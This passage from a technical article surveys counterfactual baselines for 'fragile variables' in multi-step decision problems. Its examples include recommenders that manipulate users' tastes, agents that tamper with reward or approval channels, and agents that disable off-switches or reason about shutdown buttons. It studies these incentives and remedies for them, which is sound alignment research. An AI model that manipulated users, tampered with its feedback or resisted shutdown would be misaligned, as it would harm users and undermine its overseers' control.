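# Counterfactual baselines for fragile variables in multi-step decision problems

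## Fragile variables and the value they would have had

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show a person. Its designers usually train it to raise some measure of engagement, such as clicks. Suppose they score it on how accurately it predicts what people will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can raise its score by making better predictions, which is all the designers intended, or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

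A recommender system could plausibly gain engagement by changing people's tastes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that more content may exist for some tastes than for others, and that a strong taste for one kind of content can bring more engagement than a mild one. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that social media algorithms do change people's preferences, to make them more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls this a bold and surprising claim and asks what supports it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice, so the argument that a system could gain this way is much stronger than the evidence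 that deployed systems do.

A user might read all sorts of news in January but little except one political quarrel by December. How much of this change the recommender caused depends on what she would have been reading in December otherwise. Her January tastes are not enough to determine this, because people's interests change even without a recommender. A *counterfactual baseline* is the value, or over time the path of values, that a variable would have had under some reference behaviour in place of the agent's own. Choosing the reference behaviour is hard. Carroll and colleagues start from an ideal in which a person has access to all content and can take all of it in, so that her tastes develop without being shaped by a small, biased selection. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so they substitute a user with a random feed, as an approximation to having no recommender. It is slightly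 odd to call a random feed natural, and it is only one of several candidates.

### The decision process

The usual model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states that the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance and may take account of the whole history. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected return:

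$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(x_t, a_t, x_{t+1})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $H$ the number of steps, $x_t$ the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. Many versions also discount later rewards.

Because the sum covers all the steps, an action that loses reward now can be worth taking if it brings enough reward later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example. An AI system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes such content and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy with the highest return exposes Bob at every step.

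In a *factored* MDP, the state is a list of components. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a network of working or broken machines, where a machine is more likely to fail when its neighbour has failed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use only two components in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The *robust state*, $s$, is the part that the agent may use and change to do its task ("robust" means something different in the 2025 paper's title). The other part, $z$, is the *fragile variable*, which they call delicate state. The transition function maps $s$, $z$ and the action to a new $s$ and a new $z$, so each part can affect the other.

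In their recommender example, $z$ holds the users' preferences, while $s$ holds their loyalty to the platform and the sample of users who turn up. The reasoning is that a platform may properly earn loyalty by giving good service but should not change users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues admit that where to draw this line is a complicated ethical decision.

### Subtle, manipulable and stable

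A variable is fragile in this sense if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Either property alone is less worrying. If designers can write down exactly what they want for a variable, they can reward the agent for it. If deliberately influencing the variable does little harm, then a vague reward also does little harm.

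Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state may be subtle, some of which can apply even when everybody agrees on what its value ought to be. First, there may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one into a machine, as with political views. Second, a ranking may exist that the designers don't trust themselves to describe. Third, they may have a good reward but no way to enforce it. If $z$ is the physical device that computes the reward, an agent that alters the device can also remove the punishment for altering it. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward. For example, deliberately moving the market price of an asset may count as market manipulation. Fifth, the designers may choose to leave $z$ out to keep roles separate, much as a legal system may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

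The third property is *stability*. A variable is stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad when nobody is trying to influence it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right spots but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or uses it as a mallet. They also borrow the distinction between safety and security from computing. Requiring a user to type out a phrase before deleting a repository guards against accidents but not intruders, while a secret password guards against both. A variable that is manipulable but stable is like the repository protected only by the typed phrase.

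People's preferences may not be like the puzzle box. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions. They also describe how this could fail. The content that most interests a person, given her present views, might also radicalise her, so a recommender could radicalise her just by showing her what interests her. One example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but they think one can support a claim of stability only empirically and by degrees. In their own recommender experiment, even random recommendations changed users' tastes, which counts against their suggestion of relative stability. However, the simulation, which they took from Krueger and colleagues, assumes that people come to like whatever they see.

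### Leaving the variable out of the reward

Leaving $z$ out of the reward doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence it, because $z$ affects $s$. Suppose the designers don't know what they want for a user's tastes, so they reward the agent only for active users. Tastes help determine who clicks next month and who stays on the platform, and the reward depends on exactly those things. The agent can therefore raise its return by acting on $z$ to change $s$.

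In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) make this idea precise. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if its score could differ were it able to set that variable independently of everything else its decision affects. They draw the situation as a graph whose arrows represent causal influence, and prove that the graph allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the score. The opinions a user held before she opened the feed affect her clicks, but the recommender cannot change them, so it has no control incentive over them. It does have one over her opinions after she has read the posts. Taking $z$ out of the reward removes the direct arrow from $z$ to the score but leaves the route through $s$.

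This definition excludes side effects. If a variable never affects the score, there is no control incentive, even when the best policy always shifts it in the same direction. Stability matters so much to Farquhar and colleagues because removing the incentive does not prevent accidental harm.

### Two uses of a baseline

Designers can use the fragile variable's baseline value $\bar z$ in two ways. With a *deviation penalty*, the agent receives its task reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times the distance between the actual $z$ and $\bar z$. With *imputation*, the designers compute the return as though $z$ had followed $\bar z$, and they use $\bar z$ instead of the actual $z$ to determine how $s$ changes.

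The penalty comes from research on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts a scaled deviation from the reward at every step, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) finds the same structure in most proposals of this kind. These proposals usually compare whole states of the world, but the same subtraction works for $z$ alone.

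In a hypothetical example, a recommender shows a user ten posts in each of two weeks. A balanced feed earns five clicks each week and leaves her tastes at their baseline. An outrage feed earns only four clicks in the first week but narrows her tastes, so it earns eight in the second. The ordinary return is 10 for the balanced feed and 12 for the outrage feed. If the outrage feed moves her tastes three units from the baseline, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ per unit lowers its return to 9, below the balanced feed's return. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its return is 10.5, which is still higher than the balanced feed's. Imputation needs no such weight, because the designers count the second week's clicks as though her tastes had stayed at the baseline. The outrage feed's return is then at most 4 + 5 = 9.

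The penalty and imputation differ more when something other than the recommender changes the user's tastes. Suppose a friend gets her interested in cycling, a change the baseline did not include. The penalised recommender loses reward for as long as she stays interested, and can regain it by steering her off the subject. The penalty therefore creates a control incentive to move her tastes back towards the baseline. Imputation creates no control incentive, because her actual tastes no longer affect the score. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that having no incentive to change a person's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them, and is often better, because good arguments and evidence ought to be able to change people's minds.

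Imputation also has drawbacks. It does not protect $z$ from accidental damage by the agent, whereas a penalty at least counts the damage. A recommender scored on tastes the user no longer has will keep serving posts that suit those tastes unless the designers restart the baseline from her current tastes.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy for the recommender is a form of imputation. They propose rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for her actual clicks. They warn that the model must predict what she would have clicked if the earlier posts had not influenced her. *Discovering Agents* (2022) objects that, on one plausible reading, such a system still adapts its behaviour to changes in how its recommendations influence people. This is a reason to check how the model came about before trusting the graph.

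The two uses can also be hard to tell apart. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues measure the distance between the actual and baseline courses of a user's tastes. They take the items she chose and subtract the engagement those items would earn under her baseline tastes from the engagement they earn under her actual tastes. If a designer subtracts that distance from ordinary engagement at full weight, the actual-taste terms cancel, leaving only engagement under baseline tastes. The result resembles imputation, except that she still chooses the items with her actual tastes, so the recommender can still gain by influencing what she chooses.

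### Why many steps make the question hard

A baseline for one action and its immediate result needs only a single forecast. Over a year of recommendations, three problems arise, the first of which is that the variable changes on its own. Part of the change in a user's tastes between January and December would have happened under any feed. The baseline has to reproduce that part (the *drift*), or the agent will be held responsible for changes it did not cause.

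An action's effects can also be delayed. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door on its way to the shop, letting in wind that later knocks over a vase. A comparison made right after the door opens would miss this effect because the vase is still intact, so someone has to decide how far ahead to look and what to assume the agent does in the meantime.

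Earlier actions also alter the conditions for later ones. After fifty recommendations, a user is no longer the person she would have been without them, so "what would have happened otherwise" can mean otherwise from the beginning or otherwise from now on. Doing nothing has different consequences in a parked car than when the agent is driving on a motorway, where, as Lindner and colleagues remark, it likely ends in a crash. They add that in a chaotic environment almost any action makes later states diverge from those that inaction would have produced. Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency* that people may have made decisions that rely on a change the agent brought about long ago. Users may also resist this influence, and Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, model people who use a platform less to keep their opinions from drifting.

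Researchers also disagree somewhat about what a reference behaviour is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues treat it as what happens by default, which may well be bad, so outcomes that would have happened anyway don't count against the agent. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy, and Farquhar and colleagues look for a trustworthy one. A behaviour can easily meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

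The main candidates are these:

- Under a *fixed-state baseline*, the variable keeps a recorded value, usually its starting one.
- Under a *natural-evolution baseline*, it follows an assumed rule of change that does not mention the agent's actions.
- Under an *inaction baseline*, it follows the path it would take if the agent only ever chose a do-nothing action.
- Under a *default-policy baseline*, it follows the path it would take if a trusted policy acted in the agent's place.

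The designers can run any of the last three once from the beginning (*start-anchored*) or restart it from the actual state at each decision (*re-anchored*).

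## Definitions of the baseline trajectory

A designer who uses a baseline needs a value $\bar z_{t+n}$ for the fragile variable $n$ steps after a decision at time $t$. Most of the candidates come out of one formula, which Farquhar and colleagues call the *n-step policy distribution*. It gives the probability of each value of $z$ after $n$ steps of following some policy $\pi$ from the present state:

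$$p_\pi(z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)=\sum_{h}\;\prod_{k=t}^{t+n-1}\pi(a_k\mid s_k,z_k)\;p(s_{k+1},z_{k+1}\mid s_k,z_k,a_k)$$

The product is the probability of one history $h$, in which $\pi$ gives the action at each step and the next $s$ and $z$ are drawn from the transition function $p$. The sum is over all histories that end in the given value of $z$. If $\pi$ is the agent's own policy, the result is an ordinary forecast, and an agent scored on it keeps its usual incentive to control $z$. Each baseline replaces that forecast with something else.

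| Baseline | Value given to the fragile variable | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | $\bar z_{t+n}=z_t$ | The recorded value, and that $z$ drifts little |
| Natural evolution | $\bar z_{t+n}\sim\hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t)$ | How $z$ tends to change |
| Inaction | $\bar z_{t+n}\sim p_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}(z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | Which action counts as doing nothing, and how $s$ and $z$ develop under it |
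| Default policy | $\bar z_{t+n}\sim p_{\bar\pi}(z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t)$ | A trustworthy policy $\bar\pi$, and how the whole system develops under it |

A baseline can also be re-anchored to an earlier state. A start-anchored baseline replaces $(s_t,z_t)$ with $(s_0,z_0)$ and applies the same rule for every step since the start. Naiff and Goel write start-anchored inaction as $T_\varnothing^t(s_0)$, meaning $t$ applications of the transition function with the do-nothing action $\varnothing$. Lindner and colleagues define stepwise inaction as a single do-nothing step from the previous state $s_{t-1}$. In both formulas, $s$ is the whole state of the world, so $\bar z$ is one component of the result.

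Farquhar and colleagues fix the state at its present value $z_t$ in their formula, but at its starting value $z_0$ in their description and their recommender experiment. A user who takes up cycling after the start then counts as a cyclist under $z_t$ but not under $z_0$.

They regard the default policy as the most principled choice and offer the fixed state and the natural-evolution rule as heuristics for designers who cannot simulate the whole system. A natural-evolution rule can be very simple, like the one in their recommender experiment, which slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite type of article at every step. They describe such a rule as a special case of the default policy, because averaging over everything a policy might do leaves a rule for $z$ alone. However, a designer can easily write down a rule that no available policy would produce. For example, if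 every possible feed changes people's tastes, a rule that keeps tastes fixed describes a world the platform cannot bring about.

### Three meanings of "natural"

Three papers each use "natural" to describe a different kind of baseline. None of these is the assumed rule in the table, which Farquhar and colleagues call a state baseline.

Farquhar and colleagues define the natural distribution of $z$ as the one that would follow from a default action $\bar a$. Any action can be the default, including one that changes $z$ a great deal, so "natural" only means that the value doesn't come from the action under evaluation.

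In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues use *natural preference shifts* to mean the tastes a user would develop under a random recommender, their stand-in for a person who can take in all the content there is. A random feed removes the recommender's choice of what to show, but it can still influence the user's tastes. In their simulation, the mix of items in a feed affects what a user expects to find there later, and those expectations affect what she comes to like.

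Carroll and colleagues (2024) define the *natural reward evolution* as $\mathbb P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$, where $\theta$ is the person's cognitive state, $\xi^\theta$ is the course of that state over time, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy that always does nothing. The cognitive state covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. A policy *influences* the person if it produces a different distribution of courses. So a random recommender, the standard of non-interference in 2022, will usually count as an influence under the 2024 definition.

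### The path-specific objective

Farquhar and colleagues build imputation into a training objective. They base the objective on Judea Pearl's *path-specific effect*, the part of a cause's effect that runs along chosen causal paths.

1. Fix a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions, so that only the present action $a$ remains to be chosen.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$. Run the model with $\bar a$ in place of $a$ and record the path that the fragile variable takes. Call this path $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$.
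3. In the causal graph, cut every arrow from an action to the next $z$ and every arrow from $s$ to the next $z$, from time $t$ onwards.
4. Run the model again with the action $a$. Wherever something depends on a later $z$, whether it is the next $s$, a reward or a later action, use the recorded value from $\mathbf Z_{\bar a}$.

With two steps, the ordinary model gives $s_1=f(s_0,z_0,a)$ and $z_1=g(s_0,z_0,a)$. The modified model keeps $s_1$ but replaces $z_1$ with $\bar z_1=g(s_0,z_0,\bar a)$. The agent's next action is $\pi(s_1,\bar z_1)$, and $s_2$ follows from $s_1$, $\bar z_1$ and that action. The action $a$ still has its full effect on the robust state, and through it on the rewards.

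The path-specific effect of $a$ is the return it earns in the modified model minus the return that $\bar a$ earns there:

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},a}(\epsilon)-\mathcal U_{\pi,\mathbf Z_{\bar a},\bar a}(\epsilon)$$

The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for all the chance events, which are the same in both runs. The second term is the return from the default action. It doesn't depend on $a$, so the designers can drop it and train the agent on the first term alone, which is the ordinary return with an imputed $z$.

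No control incentive remains. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive requires a chain of arrows from the decision through $z$ to the score, and after step 3 no chain leads from the decision to any later $z$. The arrows from $z$ to the robust state and the rewards can all stay.

The arrows from $s$ to $z$ have to be cut as well as the direct arrows from actions to $z$, because actions can also affect $z$ through $s$. For example, a recommender might be able to change people's tastes only by keeping them on the platform for longer.

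For the same reason, the imputed value must not depend on anything that the present action affects. A designer could accidentally violate this requirement with a natural-evolution baseline. Suppose the rule $\hat p$ predicts next week's tastes from this week's tastes and hours on the platform, and the designer applies it ten times in a row, using the actual hours each week. The recommender can then change the baseline by changing those hours, which gives it an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids this because it uses only $s_t$, the robust state before the action.

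Step 2 requires a model of how the world would have gone. In problems with more than one decision step, experiments can provide the effects Step 2 needs only under further assumptions.

### Replacing one action or the whole policy

In the definition of the objective, the agent takes $\bar a$ once and then returns to $\pi$, the policy it expects to follow anyway, whereas in the formula for the default-policy baseline, the agent follows $\bar\pi$ at every step.

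Suppose each week of outrage narrows a user's tastes by one unit, and the recommender's current policy is to show outrage every week. If the designers define the baseline by replacing only this week's feed with a balanced one, her baseline tastes still narrow by nine units over the next ten weeks, whereas if they replace the whole policy with balanced feeds, her baseline tastes don't narrow at all. Under either baseline, the recommender gains nothing this week by narrowing her tastes. But under the first, it is scored as if she will soon want little but outrage, so it has a reason to stockpile outrage content.

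Replacing the whole policy with a fixed one also keeps the baseline from changing as training changes $\pi$. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the standard convergence results for training algorithms apply only if the imputed value doesn't depend on the current policy.

Jessica Taylor had proposed the core of this approach in 2016, in a blog post called *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credited the original idea to Chris Olah. In her notation, $A$ is the agent's action, $B$ is the quantity whose influence the agent should ignore, and $C$ is the outcome. For two probability distributions over actions, $d$ and $d'$, she defines

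$$v_d(d')=\mathbb E\left[U(C)\right],\quad A\sim d,\; A'\sim d',\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),do(B))$$

The notation $do(\cdot)$ means setting a variable from outside. The agent's usual behaviour $d$ generates $B$, so the agent's own policy is in effect the baseline. A candidate behaviour $d'$ is then scored with that $B$ held fixed, and Taylor calls $d$ optimal if no $d'$ scores higher than $d$. She shows that an optimal $d$ always exists, although it may have to be random.

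In Taylor's example, a system can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which a person presses the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the button isn't pressed, the system scores one point per paperclip. If it is pressed, the system scores 10 for having shut down at once, 5 for having pressed the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions. No single action is optimal in Taylor's sense. If the system shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and making ten paperclips would have scored higher. If it makes ten paperclips, a person presses the button, and shutting down at once would have scored higher. The only solution is to do each half the time. Because the system ignores its own influence on the button, it then expects a score of 5, but its actual score is always 0, since it makes either no paperclips or ten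 that don't count.

A reader's comment under Taylor's post describes a side effect of this rule. Suppose a coin flip determines whether a person will press the button, and the system sees the result before it acts. The system should use this information, but it doesn't, because Taylor's rule draws $B$ afresh without regard to the coin. Farquhar and colleagues' formulas handle this case better because they condition on the present state. If $s_t$ includes the coin, the imputed value of the button depends on the result of the flip.

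A reply to Taylor, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests generating $B$ from a separate, fixed distribution over actions, in effect a default policy. One commenter objects that such a baseline may be unrelated to the system's real behaviour. If the fixed distribution consists of random actions that never lead anyone to press the button, the system will be sure that nobody will press it and won't make any effort to check.

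Another commenter points out that the system could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if its ticket loses. Given that the button was not pressed, the ticket must have won, so the system expects a prize. This works only if the designers treat the state of the button as evidence. If they set the button from outside, as Taylor's $do(B)$ does, an unpressed button gives no information about the ticket.

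### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their objective with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, beside a river, and the person's position is the fragile variable. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
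| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person goes into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a return of 0 + 10 = 10. Farquhar and colleagues judge this behaviour by an "oracle" return that also subtracts 11 for barging, which gives 10 − 11 = −1. The designers could add that penalty to the reward themselves in a world this small, but the example assumes they don't know how large it should be.

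When the agent imputes the person's position with a fixed-state baseline, it evaluates every plan as though a person who is now on the path will remain there. The short path then earns nothing, even after barging, and the long path earns 1, so the agent takes the long path. The ordinary, imputed and oracle returns all equal 1.

An agent that barges first and then takes the long path also has an imputed return of 0 + 1 = 1. Imputation removes the gain from barging but doesn't penalize it, so something else has to break the tie, such as a discount on later rewards or a small penalty per step.

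In a second version, the agent takes a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the baseline restarts from the actual position, and the agent deliberately takes the short path for a reward of 10.

| Agent | Ordinary return | Imputed return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 | 1 |
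| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last agent's ordinary and oracle returns differ by about 0.5. Since the penalty is 11 per push, the agent must have pushed the person during about one episode in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues present its use of the short path as an advantage, because an agent that never took that path would be penalized for its accidents and gain nothing from them. They add that designers want this behavior "in many cases". Designers may not want it here, since the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

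The example also shows how designers can bring back the incentive to barge by restarting the baseline at each step. The agent must evaluate a whole plan using the person's position recorded before the plan begins. If the designers instead compute each step's reward using the person's position at the start of that step, and train the agent on the sum, then barging changes the position used for the second step. Barging and then taking the short path therefore earns 10 again.

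### When doing nothing is undefined or dangerous

An inaction baseline needs an action that counts as doing nothing. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues assume that one exists but concede that it can be hard to define in practice. A recommender could do nothing by showing an empty page, the newest posts in order, or last week's feed again, and each would affect a user differently. For a system that produces text, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string. Carroll and colleagues think designers who cannot clearly define inaction should be even more careful about the system's influence on people.

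The baseline can also be defined as a world where the agent was never deployed or as one where it is deployed but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) used the first definition and later work used the second. People may behave differently around an idle robot than they would without one, so the two baselines can diverge before the agent has done anything.

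Even a well-defined do-nothing action can be harmful. Naiff and Goel extend the familiar self-driving car example to any task that requires a sequence of actions and causes damage if it stops halfway. Stepwise inaction suffers most from this problem because it models an interruption at every step. Using inaction from the initial state as the baseline doesn't always solve the problem either. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the initial state.

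The harm a bad baseline does depends on how the designers use it. Suppose a user has just told a counselling chatbot something painful, and her state of mind is the fragile variable. Under an inaction baseline, the chatbot does not reply and she becomes more upset. A deviation penalty would punish the chatbot for leaving her calmer than silence would have. Imputation would not reward the chatbot for upsetting her, but it would score later replies as though she were already more upset, so the chatbot would learn to talk to somebody in a worse state than she is in.

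One way around the problem is to use handing over control, rather than inaction, as the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy for systems that can delegate to a human at every step. The reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates. For the car, the baseline would be a human driving instead of nobody. Kosoy's value measures the agent's performance, so applying the same reference to a fragile variable would take a further step. The designers would have to predict the human's actions, including their effect on $z$.

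Another option is to set a separate default for each kind of action. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out a contract that charges AI agents a toll for side effects, and compares each intended action with the version that commits the agent to the least in the outside world. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for paying an invoice it is drafting the payment for somebody to approve. These defaults are much easier to define than "doing nothing", and stopping at a draft seldom leaves anything half done.

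Defaults that differ by action work for penalizing single actions but not for imputation, because the agent's choice of action also determines the baseline. If the draft of one message would leave the fragile variable in a state that benefits the agent more than the draft of another would, the agent can choose its message for that reason. The path-specific objective needs a single default that stays the same whichever action the agent is considering.

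### Who chooses the default policy

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a default policy that they know to be safe, though they warn that this takes time and isn't always feasible. For tasks that need continuous control, they call designing a safe baseline an open problem.

The person who picks the default may also have an interest in the result. A company that compares a new recommender with its present one doesn't count any influence the present one already had against the new one. The 2026 contract addresses a similar conflict of interest by fixing its defaults in advance, so that an operator can't look at the toll and then choose the default that makes it smallest. Somebody still has to choose a good default at the start.

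A policy that looks neutral can still change $z$. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, the default policy was random recommendations, which themselves changed tastes, so the baseline included a shift that the platform would have caused. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues claimed less for their random feed. They treated it as one example of a change they somewhat trust, and accepted that the penalty would also fall on some harmless recommenders whose effects differed from it.

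Sometimes the default policy decides what the agent's goal is. This happens when the fragile variable is the reward function itself, a case that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). They imagine an agent that takes its goal from a message in an envelope. If the message is the one somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't affect it, which corresponds to a fixed-state baseline. If it is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own goal. If it is what the envelope *would* have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again has no influence. It can still write a message, but doing so tells it nothing about what would have been there. In general, for a default policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$, the probability that $R$ is the right reward function is

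$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n,\rho)$$

Here $h_n$ is a complete history, $\rho$ is the rule the agent uses to learn a reward function from a history, and $\eta_\pi$ is the resulting distribution. As in the n-step policy distribution, the sum covers everything that could happen under the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues test this in a small grid world where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each turn subtracts 0.1. The father is one square away and the mother two. In one version, the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to name either career. An ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer, and expects to score 5.2. But the designers' default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer is correct by definition. By that standard the ordinary agent scores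 only 2.45, while an agent trained with the counterfactual rule asks the mother and scores 5.0. The mathematics doesn't determine which parent should be the default, and if the designers had chosen the father, the ordinary agent would have been entirely right.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues propose *counterfactual reward functions* on the same principle in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Users may update the agent's reward function as it works, but the agent optimizes the reward function they would have ended up with if it had followed a safe policy. It can learn to estimate this function if the process that produces updates works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. However, the agent may ignore a real update if its users would not have made that update under the safe policy. This could easily happen when a user corrects the agent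 for something a safe policy would never do.

The default policy can also be the agent's own, as in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), where a person trains an agent by approving or disapproving of actions. If she always judges the action the agent has just taken, the agent can learn to tamper with the channel that carries her judgement. For example, if it can jam the channel so that every judgement comes out as approval, jamming earns full approval and training reinforces it. With *decoupled approval*, she instead judges a second action, drawn separately from the same policy. Jamming still inflates the judgement, but the approval goes to whichever action was drawn, so jamming gains no advantage.

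Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a default-policy baseline with $\bar\pi=\pi$ and a different random draw. Designers don't need to find a trustworthy policy, but the approval channel has to withstand whatever the agent's current policy does to it.

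## Offsetting, delayed effects and when the baseline starts

Suppose a user's interest in astronomy is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 and fades by 2 points a step. At step 0 the recommender adds a documentary to her watchlist. Most actions at step 0 would affect her interest at step 1, but she takes two extra steps to get round to the film, so it adds 6 points at step 3. The recommender does nothing after that.

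Her interest is the fragile variable $z$. The table compares its actual path with three baselines that all start at step 0. Under the default policy, a feed adds 1 point at every step, so her interest fades by 1 point instead of 2.

| Path of $z$ | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Actual minus baseline at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 50 | 48 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 46 | |
| Starting value | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | −4 |
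| Inaction | 50 | 48 | 46 | 44 | 42 | 40 | +6 |
| Default policy | 50 | 49 | 48 | 47 | 46 | 45 | +1 |

Only a comparison with the inaction baseline shows the film's effect. Comparing with the starting value ignores 10 points of downward drift, so a user whose interest the recommender has raised looks like one who is just losing interest. Comparing with the default policy hides most of the film's effect, because that policy would also have added 5 points.

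A deviation penalty can even favour adding the film. Suppose the designers subtract 1 from the reward for each point of deviation, in either direction, at each of steps 1 to 5. With the starting value as the baseline, a recommender loses 30 by doing nothing and only 12 by adding the film. With the default policy as the baseline, it loses 15 by doing nothing and 9 by adding the film. With inaction as the baseline, it loses 0 and 18 respectively. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) use *interference* to mean departing from the default course of action for some purpose other than the task. If doing nothing is the default, a recommender that adds the film just to hold her interest near 50 is interfering.

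### Effects that arrive late

Start-anchored inaction counts the 6 points as soon as they arrive, but stepwise inaction never counts them. It compares her interest at each step with what it would have been if the recommender had done nothing instead of its latest action. At step 1 her interest is 48 with or without the film on her watchlist, so the penalty is 0. At step 3 her interest jumps to 50, but the recommender's latest action was to do nothing and the film was already on the watchlist at step 2, so the baseline is also 50. The total penalty is 0.

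Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same failure with an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, its breaking is the default outcome.

The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The designers simulate several do-nothing steps after the action, simulate the same number of steps without the action, and compare the results. Naiff and Goel call the second simulation the *future-inaction baseline*. With $T$ for the transition function and $T_\varnothing$ for one do-nothing step, the two states to compare $\tau$ steps after the decision are

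$$s^{b}_{t+\tau}=T_\varnothing^{\tau}(s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s^{a}_{t+\tau}=T_\varnothing^{\tau-1}\big(T(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

If $\tau=1$, this is stepwise inaction. For the film, the comparison at step 0 gives 48 against 48 one step ahead, 46 against 46 two steps ahead, and 50 against 44 three steps ahead, so the rollout has to reach at least three steps past the decision to detect the effect. If the user left films on her watchlist for ten steps, a three-step rollout would miss the effect. Naiff and Goel list the length of this window among the baseline's unsolved problems, and the designers can choose it well only if they already know roughly how long effects take.

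One-step comparisons also fail for penalties on changes in what an agent is *able* to do. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalizes actions by how much they change the agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards. In one example, the auxiliary reward is for staying switched on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$, disabling the switch at step 1 is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in auxiliary reward. Doing nothing at step 1 is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent could still disable the switch at step 2. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is exactly 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with actually being off, the penalty would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. A rollout in which the agent also does nothing at step 2 ends in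 shutdown, so comparing against it captures this larger difference.

Rollouts also have a drawback. Lindner and colleagues point out that an inaction rollout assumes the agent will never act again, so an agent considering a jump can't count on landing properly. Similarly, a recommender that plans to take the film off the watchlist at step 2, before the user watches it, is still penalized for the 6 points. Lindner and colleagues call for research on other rollout policies and suggest the agent's current policy as one candidate. Using it would count the agent's later actions in its favor, provided the agent does take them.

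### Undoing an effect

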